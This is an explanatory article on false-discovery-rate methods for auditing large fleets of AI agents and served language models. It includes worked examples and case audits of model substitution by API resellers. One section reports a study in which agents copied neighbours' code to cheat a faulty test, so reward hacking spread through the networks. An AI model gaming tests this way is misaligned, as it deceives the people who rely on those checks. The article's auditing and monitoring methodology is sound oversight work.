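# False discovery rate control when auditing large fleets of AI agents

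## How testing many agents produces false accusations

False discovery rate control is a group of statistical methods that limit the expected share of findings that are wrong. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed the idea for work such as drug screening, in which researchers test many hypotheses at once and follow up the promising ones. Geneticists and neuroscientists have since adopted it. Auditors face the same problem when they check whether thousands of AI agents behave as promised. Even if a test is rarely wrong about any one agent, it can make so many errors across thousands of agents that false accusations outnumber correct ones.

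An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses actions, such as which tool to call, which invoice to pay or what to reply. Its choices are partly random. In each situation the model assigns a probability to every possible action and the software draws one, so the same agent may act differently when the situation recurs. The agent's claimed policy is the set of probabilities that someone says it uses for these draws. Often the claim comes with a product name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats the seller of a named language model as promising a particular probability distribution over outputs for every prompt, and as breaking that promise by quietly serving a smaller and cheaper model. The claim can also be a rule of conduct. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) test recorded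 actions against a specified target policy, and suggest applying the test to risk rules in automated trading and coordination rules in autonomous driving. An agent deviates if something other than its claimed policy produced its actions. In each case the accuser must decide whether this happened, using the claim and a record of situations and actions.

### Testing one agent

A single improbable action is poor evidence that an agent has deviated from its claimed policy. Suppose the policy gives a purchasing agent a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying an invoice without asking for confirmation. If 10,000 agents follow this policy and handle a hundred invoices each, their logs will contain about a thousand unconfirmed payments. If the policy had given such payments a probability of zero, a single one would have disproved the claim. An agent's whole record can also be very improbable even when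 the agent follows its policy. Twenty choices among four equally likely tools can come out in about a trillion ways, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes finding a striking example of a model's behaviour from establishing a pattern.

An auditor needs a measure, chosen beforehand, of how far an agent's record departs from its claimed policy, and a calculation of how often an honest agent, meaning one that follows that policy, would depart at least that far. The assumption that the agent is honest is the null hypothesis. Suppose the claimed policy opens a web browser in 10% of sessions, independently, and the auditor counts browser use over 50 sessions. An honest agent would use the browser in five sessions on average, and in eleven or more with probability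 0.0094, so a count of eleven has a p-value of 0.0094. A p-value is a number that, under the null hypothesis, falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. Rejecting the null hypothesis means accusing the agent, and the accusation is false if the agent is honest. An auditor who rejects whenever the p-value is at most 0.01 is testing at level 0.01, and each test of an honest agent produces a false accusation with probability at most 0.01.

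The p-value is calculated by assuming that the agent is honest, so it is not the probability that the agent is honest. It also does not account for how common deviation is.

Power, the probability that a test detects a real deviation, depends on the deviation's size and the length of the record. An agent that opens the browser in 30% of its sessions reaches the count of eleven 92% of the time. An agent that opens it in 15% of its sessions reaches that count only 12% of the time, so the test usually misses it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured the power of tests that compare served language models with their published originals. With an average of ten samples per prompt and a significance level of 0.05, their best test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save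 money).

Auditors rarely have the claimed probabilities written out, as in the browser example, but they can often sample from a trusted copy of the agent. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives a suspect model and a trusted copy the same 20 tasks, 50 times each. Each task offers several equally suitable tools, and the auditors record which one the model picks. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two sets of choice frequencies. To estimate how large this distance gets by chance, the auditors pool the choices on each task, shuffle the labels "suspect" and "trusted", and recompute the distance, repeating the shuffle a thousand times. They reject the null hypothesis if the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. The test produced no false rejections when each of 36 models was compared with itself.

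A valid p-value limits false accusations only when the null hypothesis rules out what the agent is accused of. Wang and colleagues also kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system message, the standing instructions a provider places before a user's request. Gao and colleagues' test, which compares text, rejected in 10 of 15 such comparisons at a nominal level of 5%, while the test of tool choices rejected in one. The rejections were correct as findings about text, because the text had changed, but all were false as accusations that the provider had swapped the model. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a rejection does not prove substitution or misconduct. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a mismatch between the accusation and the hypothesis tested, and the arithmetic below assumes there is none.

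### Testing the whole fleet

Suppose an auditor tests a fleet of 10,000 agents, of which 100 deviate, without knowing which ones or how many. The test has a significance level of 0.01 and 80% power against each deviating agent. On average, the auditor accuses 99 of the 9,900 honest agents and 80 of the 100 deviating ones.

| | Accused | Not accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its claimed policy | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
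| Deviates | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Of the 179 accusations, 99 (55%) are false, even though the test performed exactly as specified. The test's level sets the share of honest agents that the auditor accuses, which is 1%. People easily mistake this for the share of accusations that are false, which rises as deviation becomes rarer. If 1,000 agents had deviated, the same test would have produced about 90 false accusations and 800 true ones, so 10% would have been false. If only ten had deviated, it would have produced about 100 false accusations and eight true ones, so 93% would have been false.

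False shares of this size occur in practice. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms that safety monitors had raised about the recorded behaviour of language-model agents. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe behaviour. The cause differs somewhat from that in the fleet. These monitors do not test at a stated significance level, and Yan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to designers who prefer too many warnings to too few. Madras and colleagues studied language models that search another model for patterns of behaviour and report what they find. Without statistical control, between about 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

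Testing a single party repeatedly also raises the chance of a false accusation. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports honestly but with sampling noise, and audited it four times, each time at a nominal 5% level. The auditor flagged the company at least once in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs, close to the 18.5% expected from four independent tests.

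### Three ways to count the errors

The goal of a correction depends on which error one chooses to limit. The choice applies to a family of tests, which consists of all the tests from which the accuser selects accusations, including unreported ones. R is the number of accusations from the family, and V is the number of those that are false.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false accusation (V ≥ 1). Without correction, the FWER for the fleet of 10,000 is practically 1. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 9,900 honest agents avoid accusation is 0.99^9,900, which is less than 10^-40.

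The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of accusations in one audit that are false, and is defined as zero if there are no accusations. The auditor never observes it because V is unknown. It varies by chance, so one audit of the fleet might produce 90 false accusations and another 110. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, its average over imagined repetitions of the whole audit. Without correction, the FDR for this fleet is about 55%.

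An auditor would prefer a guarantee about the proportion of accusations that are false in the audit at hand, but no procedure that ever accuses anyone can give one. As Benjamini and Hochberg pointed out, if every agent is honest, a single accusation makes the proportion 100%. The average of this proportion, which is the FDR, can still be small as long as accusations are rare in such fleets. When every agent is honest, the FDR equals the FWER, because the proportion is 100% whenever there is an accusation and 0% otherwise. In a fleet with some deviating agents, the FDR is never larger than the FWER and can be much smaller. Because the FDR is an average, an FDR of 5% is compatible with nineteen audits that accuse nobody and a twentieth in which every accusation is false.

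### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of making any false accusation by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over 10,000 agents, the auditor tests each agent at level 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Each honest agent has a probability of at most 0.000005 of being accused, and there are at most 10,000 honest agents, so the probability of any false accusation is at most 0.05. This bound holds for any number of deviating agents and does not require agents to be independent, which matters because agents in a fleet may share a model or a prompt.

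The correction reduces the audit's power to detect deviating agents. In the browser example, the count that triggers an accusation rises from 11 to 17, and the probability of catching the agent that opens the browser in 30% of its sessions falls from 92% to 32%. For the fleet, if the test statistic follows a normal distribution, an auditor who detects a deviation 80% of the time at level 0.01 detects it about 11% of the time at level 0.000005. The corrected audit accuses about 11 deviating agents and almost certainly no honest ones, but leaves about 89 deviating agents in service. To restore 80% power, the auditor would need about 2.8 times as many observations of every agent.

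When evidence keeps arriving, correcting for many tests delays detection. Gauthier and colleagues bound the expected time to detect a deviating agent when monitoring continues until the evidence passes a Bonferroni-type threshold. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of agents divided by the tolerated error. At a tolerated error of 5%, going from one agent to 10,000 raises that logarithm from 3.0 to 12.2. For this reason, they call FWER control overly strict for large games. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, correcting for four audits reduced the honest company's risk of ever being flagged to 6.5% or less. It also increased the average detection time from 2.7 rounds to 4.2 for a company that reported the most flattering of five estimates each time.

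When a family of tests is small and the deviations are large, controlling the FWER may lose very little power. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports an audit of seven services nominally offering the same language model: the developer's own, as a control, and six from outside vendors. The analysis used Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni that also controls the FWER and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The adjusted p-value was 0.515 for the control and 0.00035 for each of the six vendors. Because the results were so clear and the audit involved named companies, there was little reason to use a weaker guarantee.

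### Choosing which error to limit

Procedures that control the FDR offer a middle ground between making 179 accusations, most of them false, and making 11 that are almost surely all correct. The best known is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In one of the simulations Benjamini and Hochberg used to introduce it, which had 32 real effects of varying size, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and the new procedure detected 65%.

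Whether an auditor can tolerate some false accusations depends on what happens to an agent after it is accused. Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind cases where a false finding does less harm the more findings there are, and screening is such a case. A laboratory that sends a hundred compounds on to further trials can tolerate five ineffective ones, but not fifty. Likewise, if an auditor accuses agents only in order to look at them more closely, false accusations use up investigators' time in proportion to their share of the list. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full test of one served model takes 1,000 queries and costs well under a dollar. If the auditor of the fleet retests all 179 suspects on fresh records, again at level 0.01 and with 80% power, about 64 deviating agents and one honest agent remain on the list. If a missed deviation could do serious harm, even the uncorrected list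 may be worth investigating in full, since 179 investigations would find 80 deviating agents, while examining the same number of agents at random would find about two.

This reasoning fails when an accusation carries an immediate penalty, such as automatically suspending an agent, ending a contract or putting a company's name in the newspapers. The harm to an honest operator is then the same whether the auditor was right about ten others or a thousand. Yet an FDR of 5% permits more false accusations as the number of true ones grows, with about 53 false accusations allowed alongside 1,000 correct ones. An accuser could even raise the number allowed by adding flagrant offenders to the family of tests. The rate also describes the list as a whole, and agents whose p-values only just qualified are more likely to be honest than the average suggests. For penalties of this kind, it is better to limit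 the FWER. The same is true when a single false accusation would spoil the overall conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of a trial in which doctors pick one treatment from among those declared better than the standard. An auditor who intends to replace a supplier because of any one accusation is making the same sort of decision.

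## What counts as one test: actions, sessions, agents or the whole fleet

The calculation for the fleet of 10,000 used one test per agent, but logs record single actions. Actions belong to sessions (one task or conversation from start to finish), and sessions belong to agents. An auditor can test any of these, but an error guarantee holds only for the unit tested. If an auditor tests sessions and then accuses agents, the guarantee applies to the sessions and not to the agents.

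Suppose the auditor tests every session at level 0.001 and accuses any agent with a flagged session. If the tests are independent, an honest agent with ten sessions has a 1% chance of being accused. The chance rises to 9.5% with 100 sessions and to 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, with 1,000 sessions. Busier agents are therefore more likely to be falsely accused, and an auditor who ranked operators by their number of accused agents would partly be ranking them by traffic.

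Controlling the FDR over sessions does not control it over agents. Suppose ten of 1,000 agents deviate, and an audit flags 1,000 sessions, 5% of them falsely. The 950 correct flags all fall on the ten deviating agents, but the 50 false ones arise by chance and may well fall on 50 different honest agents. In that case, 50 of the 60 agents with a flagged session (83%) are honest. Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, simulated this situation with 1,000 tests in 100 groups of ten, placing all 55 real effects in ten of the groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept the FDR within its target for individual tests but not for groups.

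### One test per agent

The simplest remedy is to reduce each agent's record to a single p-value before accusing any agent, as in the browser example. At level 0.01, an honest agent then has at most a 1% chance of being falsely accused, whether it has 50 sessions or 1,000. Having more sessions increases the test's power instead. If the claimed policy opens the browser in 10% of sessions and the agent opens it in 130 of 1,000 instead of the expected 100, the p-value is about 0.001, whereas a single session could not give a p-value below 0.1.

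Pooling works well for a slight departure spread over many sessions and badly for an agent that misbehaves once. To catch a single lapse, the auditor can calculate a p-value for each session and combine them. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of sessions. The Simes test, which is less strict, sorts the n p-values, multiplies the smallest by n, the next by n/2, the next by n/3 and so on, and takes the lowest result. For five sessions with p-values of 0.012, 0.015, 0.018, 0.4 and 0.7, the products are 0.06, 0.0375, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.7. The Simes p-value is 0.03, compared with 0.06 for Bonferroni. The Simes test is valid if the session p-values are independent, and also under a form of positive dependence, in which a low p-value in one session makes low ones elsewhere more likely.

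If one of an agent's 1,000 sessions has p = 0.000001, either method gives the agent a combined p-value of at most 0.001. Neither detects the agent that opens the browser too often, whose Simes p-value is 0.77. The auditor has to choose between pooling and combining before looking at the results, or else try both and double the smaller p-value.

Pooling also requires correctly modeling how the observations in a record depend on each other. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test whether a reseller serves the model it advertises by asking obscure factual questions and counting answers that disagree with the official model's. Their main test treats each answer as an independent trial, though they warn that answers given in the same request may have correlated errors. For resellers that divert only some requests to a cheaper model, they instead count each request of up to ten questions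 as a single observation, so the answers inside it can depend on each other in any way.

### From accused agents to particular actions

An operator who learns that an agent deviates will want to know whether it does so in its payments, its file deletions or its messages to customers. Picking out the suspicious agents and then testing each type of action within them biases the later tests, though it is the natural approach.

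*Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011 preprint of work published in 2014) gives an example that applies directly to agents. Suppose an auditor has 100 honest agents with two action types each. The auditor selects every agent with a p-value below 0.05, which is about ten agents, and then tests the two action types of each selected agent with a Bonferroni correction at 5%. About five of the 100 agents produce a false finding, as intended. But all five are among the ten selected, so about half of the selected agents have a false finding.

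Benjamini and Bogomolov correct for selection by multiplying the testing level by the proportion of agents selected. If the auditor selects R of m agents and wants an error rate of q, they test each selected agent's action types at level Rq/m. In the example, this is 0.05 × 10/100, or 0.005. Each agent then contributes an expected error of at most Rq/m. Averaging over the R selected agents reduces this to at most q/m, so the total across all m agents is at most q.

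The argument requires the p-values of different agents to be independent. It also requires that, as long as an agent stays selected, changes in its own p-values don't change how many agents are selected. The p-values of agents in one fleet may not be independent, but Benjamini and Bogomolov also prove a version for positively dependent p-values. That version applies when each agent's p-values are tested with Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg, and it allows most ordinary ways of selecting agents.

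The selection can itself be a formal test. The auditor computes a Simes p-value for each agent, selects agents with a procedure that controls the FDR, and then tests action types within the selected agents at the reduced level. This gives one guarantee about the list of agents and another about the findings within them. Occasionally the second step finds nothing, because the evidence shows that an agent deviates somewhere but is too weak to identify which action type is responsible.

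The guarantee about findings limits the share of false findings within each selected agent, averaged over the selected agents. This average can be far from the false share of all findings combined. In one of Benjamini and Bogomolov's examples, 20 selected groups have one true and one false finding each, and another 20 have 18 true findings each. Of the 400 findings, 20 are false, or 5%, but the average over groups is 25%. In another example, the average is 5% and the overall share is 26%. The average is the better measure when each operator receives a report on its own agent, and the overall share is better when a regulator publishes one long list of findings.

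No guarantee of this kind covers an individual selected agent. If the auditor selects the agents with at least one finding, every finding against a selected honest agent is false, however strict the tests were.

### Several levels at once

A regulator might want few false entries in the list of findings and also few honest agents among those named. Running a separate procedure for each goal can produce contradictions. Barber and Ramdas give an example with 20 p-values in four groups and an FDR limit of 20% at both levels. The group procedure flags a group in which the individual procedure finds nothing, and the individual procedure reports a finding in a group that the group procedure does not flag. Deleting the contradictory entries may remove true findings and so raise the proportion of false findings among those left.

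Their p-filter avoids this by requiring every finding to pass a threshold at each level. It reports an action type only if its own p-value is below one threshold and its agent's Simes p-value is below another. To set the thresholds, it estimates the number of false findings at each level by multiplying the number of tests by the threshold, then compares that estimate with the number of findings.

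Suppose the p-filter tests 20 action types for each of 1,000 agents and reports 400 findings spread over 60 agents. For a 5% limit at both levels, the threshold for action types can be at most 0.001, since 20,000 × 0.001 gives 20 expected false findings, which is 5% of 400. The threshold for agents can be at most 0.003, since 1,000 × 0.003 gives three expected falsely flagged agents, which is 5% of 60. Lowering one threshold can remove findings, which can force the other threshold down too. The algorithm therefore starts with loose thresholds and tightens each in turn until both limits hold. If an honest agent has one stray p-value of 0.001 and 19 unremarkable ones, the stray value meets the threshold for action types, but the agent's Simes p-value of 0.02 is above the threshold for agents, so the p-filter doesn't report it.

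Barber and Ramdas prove that the p-filter controls the FDR at every level if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Unlike the two-stage method, it limits the share of false findings among all findings taken together. The groupings don't have to be nested, so an auditor can group the same tests both by agent and by the tool the agent was using. The p-filter loses some power, since it never reports more findings than Benjamini–Hochberg does when applied to individual tests at the same level. The loss was slight in the simulation with 100 groups. *Catch me if you can* (2023) describes a counterpart that works with e-values, another measure of evidence.

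### Is anything wrong in this fleet?

A company deciding whether to pause a rollout or pay for a longer audit may only need to know whether any agent in the fleet deviates from its claimed policy. The global null hypothesis is that every agent follows its claimed policy. Rejecting it supports the conclusion that at least one agent deviates, but does not identify which.

It can be much easier to tell whether something is wrong in the fleet than to identify which agents are responsible. In the fleet of 10,000, the uncorrected audit produced 179 accusations. If every agent were honest, it would have produced about 100, with a standard deviation of about ten, so 179 is almost eight standard deviations too many. If the agents are independent, the auditor can be practically certain that something is wrong, even though 55% of the accusations are false.

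*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies how quickly an auditor can reach such a conclusion while data keep arriving. The auditor monitors k streams, each a sequence of measurements between −1 and 1 that average zero if the system works as intended. For each stream, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the sign of the next measurement. A measurement Z multiplies the money by 1 + λZ, where λ is the fraction staked, negative for a bet that Z will be below zero. If the average is zero, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At α = 0.01, the auditor can raise an alarm once the money reaches 100 units.

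The auditor then has to combine the k sums of money into one decision. The Bonferroni rule raises an alarm when the largest sum reaches k/α. The alternatives use a threshold of 1/α and apply it to the average of the sums, their product, or half the average plus half the product. Multiplying is safe if the streams are independent, and averaging is safe even if they aren't. Bharti and colleagues derive upper bounds on the expected time to an alarm. The table gives the dominant terms of these bounds for large k and small α, with deviations of a fixed size and constant factors omitted.

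| Merging rule | One stream deviates | All streams deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (Bonferroni) | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Half average, half product | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

The product does well when all the streams deviate because their gains compound. When only one deviates, the small losses on the others also compound and wipe out its gain. The average is always at least the largest amount of money held by any one stream divided by k, the number of streams, so it is never slower than the Bonferroni rule. Mixing the average and the product reduces the money by at most a factor of two compared with the better of them, and the betting soon recovers this loss.

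Simulations with 250 streams and α = 0.01 support this. When very few streams deviated, the maximum and the average were fastest, while the product had raised no alarm after 1,000 observations per stream. With 30% deviating, all four rules needed roughly 140 to 200 observations. With 75% deviating, the product and the mixture needed fewer than 50, and the other two took longer. Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical image classifier that made biased predictions for eight of ten groups of images, where the product and the mixture detected the bias first. After Bharti and colleagues corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, the maximum and the average detected the remaining bias first, with the mixture close behind.

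With the maximum, the auditor can accuse a single stream when its wealth passes k/α and still control the FWER. After an alarm from the average or the product, the auditor still has to find the streams responsible. The mixture looks like the obvious default, but comparing stopping times alone misses this advantage of the maximum.

### When deviations cluster

How many agents deviate may depend on what they can see of each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. Each of 12 networks held 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share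 of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

A fleet like this can go from one deviating agent to dozens within a few rounds, so an auditor cannot safely assume that either column of the table applies. Because deviation clusters, the team or neighbourhood is a sensible group for the p-filter, alongside the agent. The task is also a sensible group. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so pooling each agent's record over both problems would have diluted the evidence. The spread of deviation also depends on the model. In smaller teams, 94% of one model's agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

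Contagion also complicates what an accusation means. Vaid used released models with fixed weights. If the claimed policy is a rule of conduct, such as "do not write code to fool the tests", an agent that copies a cheat has deviated. If the claim is only that the agent runs a certain model, the same agent is honest, because copying a neighbour's cheat is part of how that model behaves. Testing agents one at a time does not show which of them would cheat in a group. Only 7% of the agents that Vaid tested alone cheated. Agents that read each other's work may also violate the independence condition that the product rule requires, even when all of them are honest.

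### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the best-known fleet audit of served language models. They tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company. The audit covered nine companies, each serving up to four of Meta's Llama models, and did not seek their agreement. The null hypothesis was that an endpoint matched Meta's published weights at either full or half precision, and Gao and colleagues rejected it only if the outputs differed from both. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if they rejected the null hypothesis in at least half of the repeats.

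The two smaller models were tested on three sets of prompts, which asked them to continue Wikipedia passages, complete code and follow instructions. The larger models were tested only on the Wikipedia passages. Without a correction, an endpoint for a small model would have had three chances to fail by chance. Gao and colleagues therefore tested each of the three sets at level 0.01/3, which keeps the endpoint's overall risk of a false alarm to at most 0.01. Eleven endpoints failed under this procedure.

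Gao and colleagues did not correct for testing 31 endpoints. If every endpoint were honest, testing each at level 0.01 would produce at most 0.31 false flags on average, so chance cannot explain all eleven flags. Chance could plausibly account for one of them, and the family-wise error rate for the list may be as high as 31%. A Bonferroni correction over all endpoints would have required p-values of about 0.0003. In most of their experiments, they estimated p-values from 1,000 simulated comparisons, which is too few to measure p-values that small.

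The choice of unit matters here too. The eleven flagged endpoints belonged to five companies. They included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together had four endpoints each and no flags. A newspaper would report this as a finding about companies. An honest company with four endpoints has up to a 4% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 1% for Anyscale, which had one endpoint in the audit. The difference hardly matters when flags are this concentrated, but the same effect makes busy agents more likely to be falsely flagged.

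A more serious doubt is whether the flags show misconduct. Wang and colleagues warned that a rejection alone does not prove it. Fang and colleagues later ran Gao and colleagues' test on honest endpoints whose role prompts, temperature settings (which control randomness) or supplementary documents differed from the reference. The test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. The eleven flags are therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than of a difference in outputs.

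### How later audits report false alarms

Later audits have put more effort into measuring false alarms on endpoints known to be honest. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three models on two kinds of graphics processor and compared each model with itself. At a nominal level of 5%, their test rejected in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials, so small hardware differences may be enough to push the error rate above the permitted level. They report a rejection rate for each commercial endpoint and treat anything above 50% as a significant difference. Two Llama endpoints reached 96% and 99%. A Gemma endpoint at 31% counted as unchanged, which is generous, given that the test rejected only 6% of the time when the same model was compared with itself. A flag can also have a trivial cause. In the same audit, Gao and colleagues' test rejected one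 Mistral endpoint every time because its interface dropped the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

In 2026, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints run by resellers, testing each at the 5% level, and reported no correction across endpoints. If all 28 had been honest, they should have expected up to 1.4 false flags, many more than in the 2024 audit. They marked two of the seven as close to the decision threshold, and a correction for 28 tests would remove those first. However, when they compared official endpoints with themselves, they got no false alarms in 16 trials, then none in another 28 with newer models and fresh questions. Two rival methods raised four and five false alarms in the first 16. The absence of false alarms in all 44 trials is reassuring, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

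*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) reports false alarms in the most detail. Its null hypothesis covers 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the advertised model, including different temperatures and default system prompts. The company collected real responses from 26 endpoints that it had classed as honest, and simulated 4,000 audits of each. It required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every endpoint, and the highest was 6.9%. A limit on each endpoint protects individual providers better than a limit on the average, which could be met even if the test constantly flagged one honest provider.

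The 10% limit on false flags still applies only to one audit of one endpoint. An auditor who tested 26 honest endpoints once each, with every rate at that limit, would expect 2.6 false flags, and hourly testing would multiply that number. Of these model audits, only *Ventor-QTest*, with its Holm correction over seven services, limits the risk of a false accusation across its whole list. For the others, readers have to estimate how many flags might be false by multiplying the significance level by the number of endpoints tested, including any left out of the report.

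## The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR with a threshold that depends on the p-values of all the agents in the fleet. If many agents have small p-values, the threshold can be loose, because a few false accusations make up only a small share of a long list of accused agents. If few do, the threshold has to be nearly as strict as Bonferroni's.

The auditor chooses the FDR limit α before seeing any results, and then takes three steps:

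1. Calculate one p-value for each of the m agents and sort them from smallest to largest: p(1), p(2), …, p(m).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) is at most kα/m.
3. Accuse the k agents with the smallest p-values, or nobody if no k qualifies.

### An audit of ten agents

Suppose an audit of ten agents with α = 0.05 produces these p-values:

| Rank k | p-value | Threshold kα/m | Within its own threshold? |
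|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0061 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | No |

The largest rank that qualifies is 5, so the auditor flags five agents. The auditor would flag two with the Bonferroni correction, which tests each agent at 0.005, and six with uncorrected testing at 0.05.

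The procedure accuses the fourth agent even though its p-value is above its own threshold. An auditor who stopped at the first such failure would accuse only three agents. The procedure instead continues to the last agent whose p-value is within its threshold, because the aim is to limit the false share of the final list. As in the p-filter, the estimated number of false accusations at a threshold t is mt. At t = 0.025 this is 0.25, which is 5% of a list of five. At t = 0.020 it is 0.2, but the list has only three agents, so the estimated false share is 6.7%. The procedure picks the highest threshold at which this share is within the limit.

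The verdict on one agent therefore depends on the evidence against others. If the fifth agent's p-value had been 0.026 instead of 0.024, the auditor would have accused only three agents and not the fourth, even though the evidence against the fourth was the same. This dependence is another reason to limit the FWER when accusations carry immediate penalties, and a dishonest accuser could exploit it.

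In the fleet of 10,000 with 100 deviating agents, again assuming normally distributed test statistics, the threshold is about 0.00018, and the auditor accuses about 35 deviating agents and two honest ones. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor caught about 11 deviating agents, and with no correction, 80, but also accused 99 honest ones. Raising the FDR limit from 5% to 10% would give about 45 correct accusations and five false ones. If 1,000 agents deviated, the threshold at the 5% limit would rise automatically to about 0.0036, and the auditor would accuse about 680 deviating agents and 32 honest ones.

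### Why the limit holds

Let m₀ be the number of honest agents. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR is at most αm₀/m if the honest agents' p-values are independent of each other and of the deviating agents' p-values. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof by altering one p-value.

Suppose the auditor sets one honest agent's p-value to zero and runs the procedure again. Let R be the number of accusations in the real audit and R* the number in the altered one. If the real audit accused this agent, its p-value was already at or below Rα/m, so setting it to zero does not change how many p-values lie within that threshold or any looser one, and R* equals R. Conversely, if the agent's real p-value is at or below R*α/m, changing it back from zero does not change the count at that threshold or any looser one, so R equals R* and the real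 audit accuses the agent. The auditor therefore accuses the agent exactly when its p-value is at or below R*α/m.

R* doesn't depend on the agent's real p-value, so when the tests are independent, R* is independent of that p-value. If R* = r, the probability that the p-value is at or below rα/m is therefore at most rα/m. When this happens, the agent is one of r accused and adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. The expected addition is at most (rα/m) × (1/r) = α/m for every r. Summing over the m₀ honest agents shows that the false discovery rate is at most αm₀/m. A longer list of accused agents makes it easier to accuse an honest one, but reduces how much each false accusation adds to the false discovery proportion by the same factor.

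If the honest agents' p-values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the FDR is exactly αm₀/m. In the fleet with 9,900 honest agents, it is 4.95%. If half the fleet deviated, it would be 2.5%, which is stricter than the auditor asked for. Some procedures recover the lost power by estimating m₀. If every agent is honest, the FDR equals the FWER, so the procedure also limits the chance of accusing anyone to α. Wang points out that the auditor accuses at least one agent exactly when the Simes p-value of the whole fleet is at most α.

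### p-values from calibration runs

The proof assumes valid p-values. An auditor who can't calculate the claimed probabilities but can run the claimed policy can get these p-values by ranking. The auditor first chooses a score that is high for suspicious records. Any program can compute the score, including another language model, as long as the auditor fixes it without using the calibration runs or the records under audit. The auditor then makes n calibration runs of the claimed policy, scores each one, and counts those that score at least as high as the agent's record. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by n + 1. If four of 999 runs score at least as high as the agent's record, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

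Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. It is valid if an honest agent's record is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. An honest agent then has one chance in n + 1 of getting the highest score, two chances in n + 1 of being among the top two, and so on. The auditor doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed.

With n calibration runs, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so an agent that deleted every file it could reach gets the same p-value as one that barely outscored all the calibration runs. To accuse k agents in a fleet of m, the auditor needs their p-values to be at most kα/m, so n has to be at least about m/(kα). In a fleet of 10,000 with α = 0.05, accusing a single agent requires a p-value of at most 0.000005 and therefore about 200,000 calibration runs. Accusing 100 agents together requires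 p-values of at most 0.0005, for which about 2,000 runs are enough.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, derived the same rule, with k as the number of deviations that an auditor with exact p-values could detect. In their simulations, power approached that of exact p-values at about the number of calibration runs given by the rule. When there were many deviations, five or ten runs could be enough, whatever the number of tests. They also proved that if n is much smaller than m, no method that uses only the scores and the calibration runs can both control the FDR and always come close to the power of exact p-values.

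Two thousand runs are enough only if 95 deviating agents outscore all of them, in addition to the five or so honest agents that will do so by luck. Each honest agent has one chance in 2,001 of doing so. The audit that accuses about 37 agents needs at least 5,400 runs. Each run also has to be as long as the record it is compared with. At the 1,000 queries per test used in *AgentProv*, 2,000 runs would take two million queries, and 200,000 runs would take 200 million.

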